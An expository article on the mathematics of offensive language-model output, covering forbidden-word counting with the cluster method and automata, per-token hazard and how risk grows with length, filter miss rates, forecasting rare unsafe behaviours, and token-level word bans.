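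A longer list needs one equation for each word, and the equations account for overlaps between the end of one word and the beginning of another. If the list already contains DARN, DARNED is redundant. Noonan and Zeilberger compare the cluster method with a more obvious one that tracks the last few letters of the string. For a single four-letter word, the more obvious method requires solving 26³ = 17,576 equations, while the cluster method requires solving one.

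### Words that overlap themselves

The count is different for "DODO" because it begins and ends with DO. The string DODODO contains it twice, starting at the first and third letters. There are again 3 × 26² = 2,028 ways to place DODO in a six-letter string, but two of them produce the same string, so only 2,027 strings are offensive.

| Letters | Strings containing DARN | Strings containing DODO |
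|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 52 | 52 |
| 6 | 2,028 | 2,027 |
| 7 | 70,304 | 70,252 |

In the cluster method, the clusters for DODO are DODO with one mark, DODODO with two, DODODODO with three, and so on. Their weights are −x⁴ + x⁶ − x⁸ + …, which sum to −x⁴/(1 + x²). Putting this sum into the formula gives (1 + x²)/(1 − 26x + x² − 26x³ + x⁴).

Leonidas Guibas and Andrew Odlyzko reached the same results by another route in *String overlaps, pattern matching, and nontransitive games* (1981), which introduced a compact record of how strings overlap. A word's autocorrelation records how it overlaps with itself as a copy slides to the right one letter at a time. Each position gets a 1 if all the overlapping letters agree and a 0 if they don't. DARN gives 1000 because the letters agree only before the copy moves. DODO gives 1010 because they agree again after two steps.

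These digits determine the whole count. Odlyzko, in *Enumeration of Strings*, turns them into a polynomial A(z), which is z³ for DARN and z³ + z for DODO, and proves that

F(z) = zA(z)/(1 + (z − q)A(z))

for an alphabet of q letters. F is the same generating function as before, written in powers of 1/z. Since the formula uses nothing about the word except its autocorrelation, HECK has exactly as many offending strings as DARN at every length.

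The formula also gives the average number of random letters needed before the word first appears. This average is the sum, over all n ≥ 0, of the probability that the word has not appeared in the first n letters. Each probability is a(n)/qⁿ, so the sum is F(q). Setting z = q makes the denominator 1, so the average is qA(q), which is 26⁴ = 456,976 letters for DARN and 26⁴ + 26² = 457,652 for DODO.

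The difference arises because occurrences of DODO tend to come in bunches. Once DODO has appeared, the next two letters need only be DO to make another. Both words are equally likely to start at any given place, so the gaps between bunches of DODO must be longer. *Shifts of Finite Type Obtained by Forbidding a Single Pattern* (Chandgotia, Marcus and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule for two words of the same length. The word with the longer average wait is absent from at least as many strings as the other at every length, and from more once the strings are long enough.

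The average wait for a word is longer than the length at which the chance that it has appeared reaches one half. Each extra letter multiplies the share of continuations without DARN by about 1 − 1/456,976. That share therefore falls to a half after about 0.693 × 456,976, or 317,000, letters, about the length of a 65,000-word novel. DODO takes about 470 letters more, so self-overlap makes little practical difference for ordinary four-letter words.

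Noonan and Zeilberger call it "extremely unlikely" that a long string contains no bad words. This is true, but if the only bad word has four letters, the string must be very long. A random string of 1,000 letters has only a 0.2% chance of containing DARN. With a hundred four-letter bad words, none of which can overlap itself or another, a random string of about 3,200 letters has an even chance of containing at least one.

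### A small machine for an endless list

A filter can't store every offensive continuation and compare the model's output with the list, because there are too many to store. By the counts above, 100 forbidden tokens give more than 10⁸³ offensive continuations of 17 tokens, while the observable universe is usually estimated to contain about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

A filter for forbidden words doesn't need to store the continuations individually. Word filters already use the Aho–Corasick automaton to scan text, and deleting the states in which a forbidden string is complete makes it represent every clean string of any length. Shur (2025) describes this change in *On Minimizers of Minimum Density*, a paper about sampling stretches of DNA.

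Tracking progress towards the word DARN takes four states: "nothing yet", D, DA and DAR. From DA, the letter R leads to DAR, another D leads back to D, and any of the other 24 letters leads to "nothing yet". From DAR there is no move for N, since it would complete the word. The paths of n steps from "nothing yet" correspond one-to-one with the clean strings of n letters. Adding a fifth state for "DARN has appeared", which the machine never leaves once it enters, lets it recognise the offending strings too, and these five states are enough for text of any length.

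Counting paths through the machine gives the same numbers as the cluster method. After three letters, 16,873 strings are in the state "nothing yet", 676 in D, 26 in DA and one in DAR, for a total of 17,576. Only the string in DAR has a forbidden next letter, so there are 26 × 17,576 − 1 clean strings of four letters. Each extra letter multiplies the number of all strings by 26 and, in the long run, the number of clean strings by about 25.99994, which Shur calls the growth rate.

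The number of clean strings does not grow with length for every list. Odlyzko describes lists that no long string can avoid. If the alphabet has only A and B, and the list is AAA, BBBB and AB, every string of six letters contains a listed word. A broad enough list can therefore rule out every long output, though no sensible list of English swearwords would do so.

The automaton has to read every letter, and Guibas and Odlyzko showed that no method can do much better in the worst case. The number of clean four-letter strings shows why. Suppose a program could always decide whether a four-letter string is DARN while leaving at least one letter unread. Changing the unread letter wouldn't change the program's answer, so the clean strings would fall into groups whose sizes are multiples of 26. But there are 456,975 clean strings, which is not a multiple of 26, so the program must sometimes read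 all four letters. For strings of n letters, Odlyzko's argument shows that some require reading at least n − 3, so a filter that always skips more than three letters will sometimes be wrong.

### Offensive meaning has no such machine

All of this assumes that an operator can list what is forbidden. That is possible for slurs, at least in principle, but hate speech also includes what *Explain the Flag* (2026) describes as hostile statements about people's identity. These have no fixed wording, and the same few ordinary words can be combined into endless new statements.

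*Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) proposes dividing implicit hate speech into shallow, targeted and context-dependent kinds. These need different treatment because a model that reasons without outside knowledge may invent facts when it judges the targeted kind, while looking up facts can bring in irrelevant material that hides the sarcasm in the context-dependent kind. Sorting hate speech this way may help a classifier, but it doesn't produce a list of forbidden strings.

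*MDIT-Bench* (2025), a test for models that handle images as well as text, includes toxicity that is even harder to catch with a word list. Some of it may sound positive, and another type appears only when a picture and a sentence are seen together.

Whether a sentence is offensive can also depend on earlier sentences in the same text. "You must be so proud" is a compliment if an earlier page says the pupil came first, but a sneer if it says the pupil came last. Neither sentence has to contain a rude word. A text of ten sentences has 45 pairs that might be offensive together, and a text of 100 sentences has 4,950, not counting groups of three or more.

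For any fixed length, the set of offensive texts is finite, so if everyone agreed on which texts belonged in it, some automaton could recognise them all. But that automaton might be almost as large as a full list of the texts, which would be too long to write out. We don't yet have a short description of offensive meaning that stays correct at every length, as we do for forbidden words. A classifier is a finite program, so it gives a finite description of the texts it flags, but people still have to check its output against their own judgment, and they don't always agree with each other.

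### Why a count is not a risk

The shares calculated above would be probabilities only if a model chose every token or letter with equal probability, which no useful model does. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, "darn" would then have a probability of 0.00001 after "The kettle is", but the example model gave it 0.01, a thousand times as much. After the first half of a railway timetable, the probability of "darn" might be far below 0.00001.

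The cluster method can take some of this into account. *Generalizations of the Goulden-Jackson Cluster Method* (Kupin and Yuster, 2008) gives weights to single letters, and then to pairs and triples, since Q is much more likely to come before U than before B. Weighting single letters alone makes a large difference. If D, A, R and N have probabilities of 0.04, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.07, roughly their shares in English, a random string needs about 52,000 letters for an even chance of containing DARN, instead of 317,000. *A generalized Goulden–Jackson cluster method and lattice path enumeration* (Zhuang, 2018) extends the method to strings that must also follow the paths of a given automaton, which could enforce simple spelling rules. A language model's probabilities depend on the whole prefix, so neither extension comes close to describing one.

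Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how far real models are from choosing every token with equal probability. Their branching factor, like perplexity, is an effective number of equally likely choices per token, here averaged over texts the model itself writes. For one openly published series of models writing stories, the factor was 4.05 before instruction training, 2.35 after training on example answers, and 2.17 after further training on preferences. At those rates, a 100-token story effectively has about 10⁶¹ versions before instruction training and 10³⁴ after both stages, compared with 10⁵⁰⁰ possible sequences.

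These smaller numbers don't measure the risk either, because they don't show how many of the likely stories are offensive. Yang and colleagues also sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability at each step. A rare obscenity could fall in the discarded 10% and be left out of the calculation, but still appear when an operator runs the same model without that cutoff.

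## How the chance of offensive output grows with length

The chance that a text contains something offensive depends on the probability that the model writes something offensive at each step and on the number of steps. A short formula combines the two, but it is harder to know how the probability varies between prompts and over the course of a text. Plausible assumptions about this variation give similar estimates for a paragraph but vastly different ones for a book.

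### Hazard and the at-least-once formula

The hazard at token t, hₜ, is the probability that this token makes the text offensive, given that the text before it is acceptable. Medical statisticians use the same word for the chance that a patient who has survived until now dies in the next month.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 texts from "The kettle is", and the hazards of the first three tokens are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.005. After one token, 990 texts are still clean. The second token spoils 2% of those, leaving about 970, and the third spoils 0.5% of the rest, leaving about 965. The share still clean is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.995 = 0.965, so the chance of at least one offence is about 3.5%. For n tokens the rule is:

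P(at least one offence) = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ) = 1 − ∏(1 − hₜ)

Like the product rule for the probability of a continuation, the formula doesn't assume that tokens are independent. It counts only the first offence, so a second "darn" makes no difference. If the output quotes something hateful and condemns it in the next sentence, the operator has to decide whether the quotation counts as an offence even though the condemnation follows.

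If the hazard h is the same at every token, the formula for n tokens becomes 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ. For an invented hazard of 1 in 100,000, the risk is 0.1% at 100 tokens, 1% at 1,000, 9.5% at 10,000 and 63% at 100,000, about the length of a novel. While the risk is small, it is close to the sum of the hazards, so ten times the length means about ten times the risk. The growth slows later because many texts already contain an offence.

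### How much a filter has to catch

If a filter misses a share m of offences and removes the others without ending the text, the remaining hazard is about m × h. The miss rate must therefore fall to a tenth to keep the risk the same in a text ten times as long. With a hazard of 1 in 100,000 per token and a target risk of 0.1%, a filter must catch 90% of offences in a text of 1,000 tokens, 99% in one of 10,000 and 99.9% in one of 100,000.

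The word list that Gehman and colleagues applied to GPT-2 left roughly six in seven toxic outputs in place. By the same arithmetic, a text filtered this weakly can be only about a sixth longer than an unfiltered one at the same risk.

A filter that halts the text at the first offence it catches does a little better on long texts than one that removes the offence and lets the model continue. An offence reaches the reader only if the halting filter misses the first one, so the risk is m × (1 − (1 − h)ⁿ), which can never exceed the miss rate m. With a miss rate of 10% and 100,000 tokens, the risk is 6.3%, compared with 9.5% for the filter that removes offences. But the halting filter also cuts off 57% of the texts.

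Both calculations treat the miss rate as fixed, but it may rise with length because guard models, which are classifiers built from language models, can lose recall on long text. A filter would need a lower miss rate on longer outputs to keep the chance of offensive output from growing.

### When the hazard varies

A constant hazard is the easiest assumption and probably the least realistic. If instead 1% of prompts have a hazard of 1 in 1,000 at every token and the other 99% have none, the average hazard at the first token is still 1 in 100,000. At 1,000 tokens, the risky prompts have a 63% chance of producing an offence, so the overall risk is 0.63%. The overall risk can never exceed 1%, because the other prompts never produce an offence.

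The result is different again if any text can include risky topics. In the last column of the table, each 100-token passage has a 1% chance of being about one, such as a quarrel in a story, and the hazard within such a passage is 1 in 1,000.

| Tokens | Same hazard everywhere | 1% of prompts are risky | 1% of passages are risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.63% | 0.95% |
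| 10,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1.0% | 61% |

An operator who tested only short replies couldn't tell these cases apart, even though the risk at 100,000 tokens is about sixty times higher in two of them than in the other.

When the risk depends on the prompt, texts from risky prompts tend to become offensive early, leaving fewer of them among the clean texts. After 1,000 tokens, only 0.37% of the texts that are still clean came from a risky prompt, and the average hazard among clean texts has fallen from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 270,000. In general, if each prompt has its own constant hazard, differences between prompts make the overall risk lower than it would be if every prompt had the average hazard.

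The average number of offences doesn't fall in the same way. If the model keeps writing after an offence and the hazard stays the same, a text of 10,000 tokens contains 0.1 offences on average in all three cases. With risky prompts, the offences are concentrated in 1% of the texts, which contain about ten each. One offence may also make another more likely, as when a character who has started swearing goes on swearing. For the same average number of offences, such clustering means fewer texts contain any.

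In real models, toxicity does vary widely between prompts. In Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023), *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT*, only 13 of 52,002 responses to a wide range of ordinary instructions scored above 0.5 for toxicity. Some of the 13 prompts were explicit requests for abuse, such as an insult using alliteration. Others were questions about language whose answers had to contain a rude word, such as a request to replace "stupid".

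In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) sampled five responses from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to each of 50 adversarial prompts, and judged 72.4% of the responses safe. All five responses were safe for 56% of the prompts, compared with the about 20% expected if every prompt had carried the same risk and the responses had been independent. Some prompts nearly always produced safe responses and others nearly always produced dangerous ones, as in the second case in the table, though 50 prompts is a small sample.

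The hazard can also change within a response. When a user asks for something harmful, a model usually either refuses or starts to comply in its first few words, and continues that way. *TrustLDM* (Mo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that identified the early tokens as the main place where safety training acts in models that write from left to right. The hazard may be close to zero for the rest of the response after "I can't help with that", but close to one within a few sentences of a helpful opening. The risk then rises steeply at first and levels off, so a longer answer adds little.

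However, a model that starts unsafely can still give a safe answer. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and Jiang and colleagues judged the two parts separately for R1 and smaller models in the same family. On StrongReject, a set of policy-violating requests, the answer was unsafe in 61% of the cases where the reasoning was unsafe and in 4% of those where it was safe. On adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, the figures were 82% and 12%. The models therefore recovered from unsafe reasoning in 39% of cases on StrongReject and 18% on WildJailbreak. Part of the difference between the cases with safe and unsafe reasoning must come from the prompts, since a request that leads to bad reasoning is likely to lead to a bad answer too.

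### The dispute over compounding errors

Yann LeCun's well-known argument that language models can't be made reliable also assumes a constant hazard. LeCun (2024), then Meta's chief AI scientist, presented it in lecture slides. If each token has probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. With e at 1%, only 37% of 100-token answers would be correct. LeCun concluded that models of this kind "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc." without a major redesign. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he repeated the claim at New York University in September 2025.

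Nobody disputes the algebra, but *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), a post on a Stanford website, places the disagreement in the assumptions that errors are independent and that a model can't recover from them. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun conceded part of this in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, when he called independence a strong assumption. Fridman asked whether training might pull a model back towards the truth after a mistake.

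A related worry is that each mistake takes the model further from the text it was trained on, to passages for which it has never seen a correct continuation. In the forum discussion *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, one participant replies that unfamiliar text isn't necessarily incoherent or untrue. Almost any long text is new to the model, even when it is good.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, offer a replacement for the formula. They divide the tokens of a text into k key tokens, which settle facts, logic or changes of topic, and n − k others, which grammar and context largely determine. The chance of a correct text is then about

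(1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e_key and e_non are the error rates for the two kinds. They expect e_non to approach zero as context accumulates, so that nearly everything depends on k. If e_key is 1% and other tokens never fail, a text of 10,000 tokens with 100 key tokens, the square root of its length, is correct 37% of the time. If the number of key tokens stops growing at 20, the figure stays at 82% however long the text becomes. Under LeCun's formula with the same 1%, it would be effectively zero.

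The weak point is the assumption about how k, the number of key tokens, grows. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that about 9% of the tokens in natural text depend on distant context. If that share is the same at every length, k grows in proportion to n, and the decay is still exponential, though about eleven times slower. The gentler curves require key tokens to become rarer as a text gets longer, which the researchers hypothesize. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

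Independence matters less than the dispute suggests. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, treats the chance that an output stays acceptable as a survival probability, much like the product of (1 − hₜ) above. He proves that if every step has a probability of at least ε of pushing a still-acceptable output past the permitted error, the chance that the output is acceptable after L tokens is at most e^(−εL), even if the steps are not independent. Here e is 2.718…, not LeCun's error rate. Smaller errors make a later failure more likely, because they use up some of the permitted error.

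The hazard is the chance that the next token makes the output offensive, given that it has been inoffensive so far. If the hazard never drops below some fixed level above zero, the chance of an inoffensive output falls at least exponentially with length. If the hazard is instead 1% divided by the token's position, so 0.5% at the second token and 0.33% at the third, the total risk is about 11% at 100,000 tokens and keeps rising. If it is 1% divided by the square of the position, the total risk never exceeds 1.7%. In general, the total risk approaches 100% only if the hazards add up to infinity. Real systems may have no minimum hazard above zero. Many sample only from the most likely tokens, so the hazard for a single forbidden token is exactly zero at any step where no offensive token is among them.

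Correcting a mistake later in the output helps less with offensiveness than with truth. A model can fix an arithmetic mistake two lines later and still give the right answer, but it can't undo a child's exposure to the word "darn". Later correction helps mainly when the first mistake is hidden from the reader, for instance in hidden reasoning, or when later text changes the meaning of what came before.

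An external filter can help the output recover from errors. Majumdar shows that a perfect checker, which inspects the text at intervals and repairs errors, slows the decay by stopping old errors from making new ones more likely. He expects this to work well for program code, where most mistakes are visible locally, and poorly for poetry, where a line may depend on others that haven't been written yet. Some offensive text is also visible locally, so a checker can spot a slur at once, but an insulting comparison may become clear only in its second half. Real classifiers are also far from perfect.

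### The chance over many outputs

An operator usually cares about all the outputs a model produces, and the at-least-once formula applies to them too. If output i is offensive with probability pᵢ and the outputs are independent, the chance that at least one is offensive is 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ).

The cleanest test is to give the model no prompt. Gehman and colleagues had five models from 2018 to 2020 each write 10,000 outputs of up to 20 tokens, starting only from a beginning-of-text marker. They estimated the expected maximum toxicity in random samples of different sizes from each model's outputs. This maximum passed 0.5 within 100 outputs for all five models, reaching 0.65 for GPT-2, and passed 0.9 within 1,000 outputs for most of them. It rose fastest for GPT-1, which the researchers link to toxic language in the books it was trained on. A model set to write in the style of Wikipedia had clearly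 lower scores.

GPT-2 had a 33% chance of producing at least one toxic output in 25, which implies a chance of about 1.6% for each output and 80% for at least one in a hundred. Differences between prompts can't distort this arithmetic, because every output here starts from the same point. A hundred of these outputs contain at most 2,000 tokens, but they aren't equivalent to one text of 2,000 tokens, since each starts afresh and a long text builds on what it already contains.

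Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, turn the question round and ask how many responses to a prompt a model writes before the first unsafe one. They call this number the time-to-unsafe-sampling, T. If responses are independent and each is unsafe with probability p, T has a geometric distribution:

P(T = j) = (1 − p)ʲ⁻¹ × p

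When p is 1%, the first unsafe response comes at the hundredth attempt on average, but there is an even chance that it comes within 69 attempts and nearly a 10% chance that it comes within ten.

Estimating p is difficult when it is tiny. If a prompt produces an unsafe response once in a million attempts, ten trials will almost certainly produce none, and the tester learns only that T is greater than ten, which statisticians call a censored observation. Even 500 safe responses in a row are compatible with an unsafe rate of up to about 0.6%, at 95% confidence.

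Davidov and colleagues therefore predict a lower bound on T for each prompt rather than trying to estimate T exactly. They choose the bounds so that T is at least as large as the bound for about 90% of new prompts. They first train a model to predict how soon an unsafe response is likely to appear, then correct its predictions on a separate set of calibration prompts. For each calibration prompt, they either generate responses up to a cautious predicted bound or generate none. Stopping sooner could leave it unclear whether the bound holds, and going further would waste computation. When they estimate how often the bounds fail, they give more weight to prompts that were less likely to be selected for generation, which corrects for the selection. They then choose the least cautious setting whose estimated failure rate is at most 10%.

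The guarantee holds, up to a margin for limited data, even if the first model predicts badly, but the bounds may then be too low to be useful. The responses to a prompt don't have to be independent of each other. However, the calibration prompts must come from the same population as the new ones, and users' requests change over time.

The researchers tested the method on RealToxicityPrompts with Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, generating about 30 million responses. Their bounds held for close to 90% of test prompts at every computing budget they tried. The uncorrected predictions were too conservative, and a simpler way of allocating the budget gave unreliable bounds when the budget was small. The 90% is an average over all prompts, so an operator can't expect the same rate among the prompts with the highest bounds. A classifier decided which responses were toxic, so the bounds predict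 when it will label a response toxic, and people might disagree with its labels.

The problem is larger for companies, which test a model on perhaps a thousand prompts and then release it to millions of people. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how risky the worst prompts will be in a much larger set than the one they test. For each test prompt, they measure the probability p of the unwanted behaviour, which can be far too small to show up in a few samples. They fit a curve to the ten riskiest prompts using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict record floods from ordinary ones. On their curve, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks −log p for the riskiest prompt by a constant factor.

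In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 1 in 10^6 probability of producing offensive output, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10^4 probability. The tenfold increase in prompts has multiplied the exponent by two thirds. If the next two tenfold increases do the same, the exponent falls to about 2.7 and then 1.8, so the riskiest of 100,000 prompts should have a probability of about 1 in 60. A model that looks very safe in testing could therefore fail within days of release, even if the model hasn't changed.

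Jones and colleagues compared such forecasts with measurements on sets of up to 90,000 prompts that asked for instructions for making dangerous substances. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the test prompts, gave too low a forecast 72% of the time. The forecasts depend heavily on which ten test prompts happen to be the riskiest, and they assume that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. For most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, so the results are less certain for offensive text in general.

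More prompts and more length therefore add risk in different ways. If, as before, 1% of prompts have a hazard of 1 in 1,000 per token and the rest have none, a single text of 100,000 tokens has a 1% chance of containing an offence, because its prompt has a 1% chance of being hazardous. A hundred texts of 1,000 tokens, each from a different prompt, have a 47% chance of containing at least one offence. If the same total hazard were spread evenly across all prompts, the chance would be 63% in both cases.

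### Evidence on longer outputs

Experiments on the length of a single output seem to conflict, largely because they measure different things. Some researchers give each text one toxicity score for how offensive it is overall, while others count the texts that a judge considers harmful. As a text gets longer, its overall score can fall even though the chance that it contains something offensive rises.

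Suppose a prompt invites an insult, so that the first sentence of the reply is offensive 30% of the time and each later sentence 2% of the time. Suppose also that a reply's score is the share of its sentences that are offensive. A one-sentence reply has an average score of 0.30 and a 30% chance of containing an offensive sentence. For a 20-sentence reply, the average score drops to 0.034, while the chance of at least one offensive sentence rises to 52%. Real classifiers don't just take an average, but acceptable text around an offensive sentence can lower their scores too.

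Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 twenty prompts that asked for insults and scored the toxicity of each whole reply. They either set no length or asked for about 100 or 500 words, and the replies averaged 20, 74 and 528 words respectively. As the replies got longer, the average toxicity score fell from 0.478 to 0.463 and then to 0.382, and the highest score fell from 0.892 to 0.674. Since every prompt asked for an insult, even most of the short replies presumably contained one, so the chance of an offence could not rise much with length.

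The researchers also checked whether length alone lowers the classifier's scores. They repeated each short reply 25 times, and the scores rose slightly, which rules this out. But the test doesn't show whether harmless padding lowers the scores, because repeating an insult adds no padding. The longer replies probably did contain some, because it is hard to keep up an insult for 500 words.

Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Toxic Degeneration with Empathetic Data*, found a similar decline in much shorter texts. The model they trained to write less toxic continuations also wrote shorter ones, averaging 13.5 tokens versus 17.3 for an earlier system. To see whether brevity explained the improvement, they compared outputs of equal length, and their model was still less toxic at every length except one token. For all the models they compared, average toxicity fell as outputs approached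 the 20-token limit. They suggest that the text becomes milder as it moves away from a prompt chosen to provoke toxicity. That would be a real fall in hazard, but the outputs were not set to a fixed length, so the short and long ones may also have come from different kinds of prompt.

*TrustLDM* reports the clearest rise in harmful output with length. Mo and colleagues tested diffusion language models, which fill in a fixed number of blank positions over several rounds, not necessarily from left to right. Because the number of positions is fixed, the experimenter sets the output length in advance. The researchers gave four such models harmful requests with no added context and had GPT-4o judge the responses. About 1% were harmful at 128 or 256 tokens and about 14% at 1,024. Mo and colleagues conclude that longer outputs give a model more chances to drift into unsafe text.

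A constant hazard doesn't fit these numbers well. It would roughly double the risk between 128 and 256 tokens, where the rate hardly changed, and a rate of 1% at 256 tokens would become only about 4% at 1,024. The comparison is rough because the figures are rounded and one of the two prompt sets has only 50 questions. Still, the jump at 1,024 tokens suggests that the models behaved differently at that length. In related tests at the same length, the researchers saw repetitive and meaningless text, a sign that 1,024 positions was more than these models could handle. The experiment shows that changing the preset length changed the harmful rate, at least for these models, but it gives little indication of what happens when an ordinary chatbot writes more because there is more to cover.

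In *SafeChain*, unsafe responses from reasoning models tended to be longer than safe ones. This is only a correlation, and unsafe responses could easily be longer because harmful instructions take more sentences to write than a one-sentence refusal. Difficult prompts could also produce both longer reasoning and more unsafe answers.

Jiang and colleagues then varied the amount of reasoning directly. They had smaller models related to R1 skip reasoning, keep it to a sentence, or continue it for much longer than usual. To extend it, they inserted words such as "Wait" whenever a model was about to stop. The table gives the share of safe responses to 310 policy-violating requests.

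| Model | No reasoning | Brief | Usual | Extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 95.2% | 71.2% | 19.2% | 31.0% |
| R1-8B | 99.7% | 98.1% | 46.6% | 61.3% |
| R1-70B | 99.7% | 99.7% | 55.3% | 86.9% |

Models were least safe with the usual amount of reasoning, not the extended amount, which is evidence against length itself being the cause. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning gives a model time to reconsider. The inserted "Wait" may itself encourage the model to reconsider, so longer reasoning without it might not help. The guard model that judged the responses may also have missed more unsafe content in the longest ones. It agreed with human labels on 88% of a test set of 272 responses, but the researchers don't report its accuracy by length.

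None of these experiments measured the hazard itself. To measure it, researchers could have a model write long texts from ordinary prompts and record where the first offensive passage appears in each. The hazard at a given position is the share of texts that turn offensive at the next token, out of those that are still clean and have not ended. A text that ends without an offence would count as censored, like a prompt whose budget runs out in Davidov and colleagues' tests. People would have to check many of the passages, because a classifier that misses offences late in a long text would make the hazard appear to fall.

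## Blocking listed words during generation

An operator can also apply a word list while the model is writing, so that a listed word never enters the text. The list still misses insults and hate expressed in ordinary words, but a ten-page story no longer has to be discarded because of one match. The main complication is that the list contains words, while the model chooses tokens. A less obvious complication is that blocking a token at one step changes which texts the model tends to write.

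### Masking a token

A model doesn't compute probabilities directly. It gives every token a score, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(token i) = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_V))

Masking sets the forbidden token's logit to minus infinity before the softmax turns logits into probabilities. Since e^(−∞) is zero, the token drops out of the softmax's sum and the other probabilities grow in proportion. Suppose the only choices are "empty", "broken" and "darn", with logits of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Masking "darn" raises "empty" to 0.73 and "broken" to 0.27, so "empty" is still 2.7 times as likely as "broken".

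Some commercial services let customers add a number to a token's logit instead. Adding −100 multiplies the token's weight by about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which has the same effect in practice.

If the forbidden item is a single token, this ban works equally well at any output length, because the token has zero probability at every step.

### One word, many token spellings

Most words are harder to ban because they can be spelled with more than one sequence of tokens. A vocabulary may hold "darn" as one token, but it usually also holds shorter pieces that spell it, such as "d" and "arn", or "da" and "rn". Each of the three gaps between the letters of "darn" can be a boundary between tokens or not, so there are up to 2³ = 8 token spellings. A ten-letter word has up to 512. Models normally produce one standard spelling, but if a mask removes it, the others become more likely.

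Banning the first token of a word causes the opposite problem, because it also blocks every other word that starts with that token. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) give the example of "catatonic", which a model might write as "cat" and "atonic". Banning "cat" would also block the word for the animal. Banning "atonic" instead does less damage, but it could still block "diatonic", a term from music. A better ban has to account for the tokens before and after.

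### Banning stems or checking finished words

In the party game Taboo, a player describes a target word without using certain related words, and another player guesses it. This makes the game a convenient test of word bans. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had language models write descriptions for 194 Italian Taboo cards and compared two ways of enforcing the rules.

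The first is a fixed ban on stems. Before the model starts, a program reduces each forbidden word to its stem, then masks every token that begins with the stem or forms the beginning of it, for the whole description. This banned an average of 469 tokens per card, out of a vocabulary of about 262,000. On one card it banned 2,171, because the forbidden phrase "per la miseria" contains "per" (for) and "la" (the). The ban removed both everyday words, along with unrelated ones such as "larghezza" (width).

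The second method checks each word only after the model has written it. The program compares the word's stem with the forbidden stems. If it matches one, the program deletes the word, masks its first token at that position only, and lets the model continue from there.

The table gives the share of descriptions that contained none of the forbidden words, no related forms of them, and no use of the target word. For the "Instructions" column, the prompt listed the words to avoid, but nothing prevented the model from using them.

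| Model | No restriction | Instructions | Stem ban | Finished-word check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.0% | 91.2% | 98.5% | 96.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | 24.7% | 72.2% | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b with reasoning | 34.0% | 97.4% | 92.3% | 87.1% |

The stem ban never let a forbidden word through, and the finished-word check let through at most three in 194 descriptions. Nearly all the remaining failures were descriptions that gave away the target word, which neither method blocked. For gpt-oss-20b without reasoning, that happened in 3.1% of descriptions with instructions alone and in 17.5% with either ban. With the most closely related words blocked, the model seems to have used the closest word still available. A model blocked from using one swear word may similarly choose another.

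Human players guessed the target from 38% of the descriptions written under a ban and 23% of those written from instructions, though some of the gap may be chance because there were only about 60 descriptions of each kind. Candussio and colleagues suggest that instructed models become overcautious and say too little, whereas a ban forces them to find a precise paraphrase. Bans can also cause errors. About 6% of the descriptions written under a ban switched into another language, and one described semolina as a small, often salty drop of liquid.

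The two bans scored almost the same with Gemma as the guesser, even though the stem ban removes far more tokens. But the descriptions were only about 19 words long, and a model that couldn't use "for" or "the" would surely write worse over several pages.

### Translating an automaton from letters to tokens

A more exact solution uses the automaton that tracks progress towards a listed word letter by letter. For "darn", its states are "nothing yet", D, DA and DAR. To make it work on tokens, a program takes each state and each token and runs the token's letters through the automaton. If they complete "darn", it blocks that token in that state. Otherwise it records the state in which the token ends. For a vocabulary of five tokens, the result is:

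| State | "ba" | "da" | "r" | "rn" | "n" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Nothing yet | DA | Nothing yet | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |
| DA | Nothing yet | DA | DAR | Blocked | Nothing yet |
| DAR | Nothing yet | DA | Nothing yet | Nothing yet | Blocked |

The table needs no state D because no token here ends right after the "d" of "darn". The model can still write "barn" as "ba" and "rn", but after "da" the mask removes "rn". If the model writes "da" and then "r", the mask removes "n". The table covers every way to spell "darn" with these tokens without banning any token outright.

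Koo, Liu and He (2024), in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*, give a general way to build such tables. They make a second automaton that reads tokens and outputs their letters, and join it to the first by a standard operation called composition. The combined automaton accepts a sequence of tokens only if the original accepts its letters. At each step, the program looks up which tokens are blocked in the current state, masks them, lets the model choose a token, and moves to the next state.

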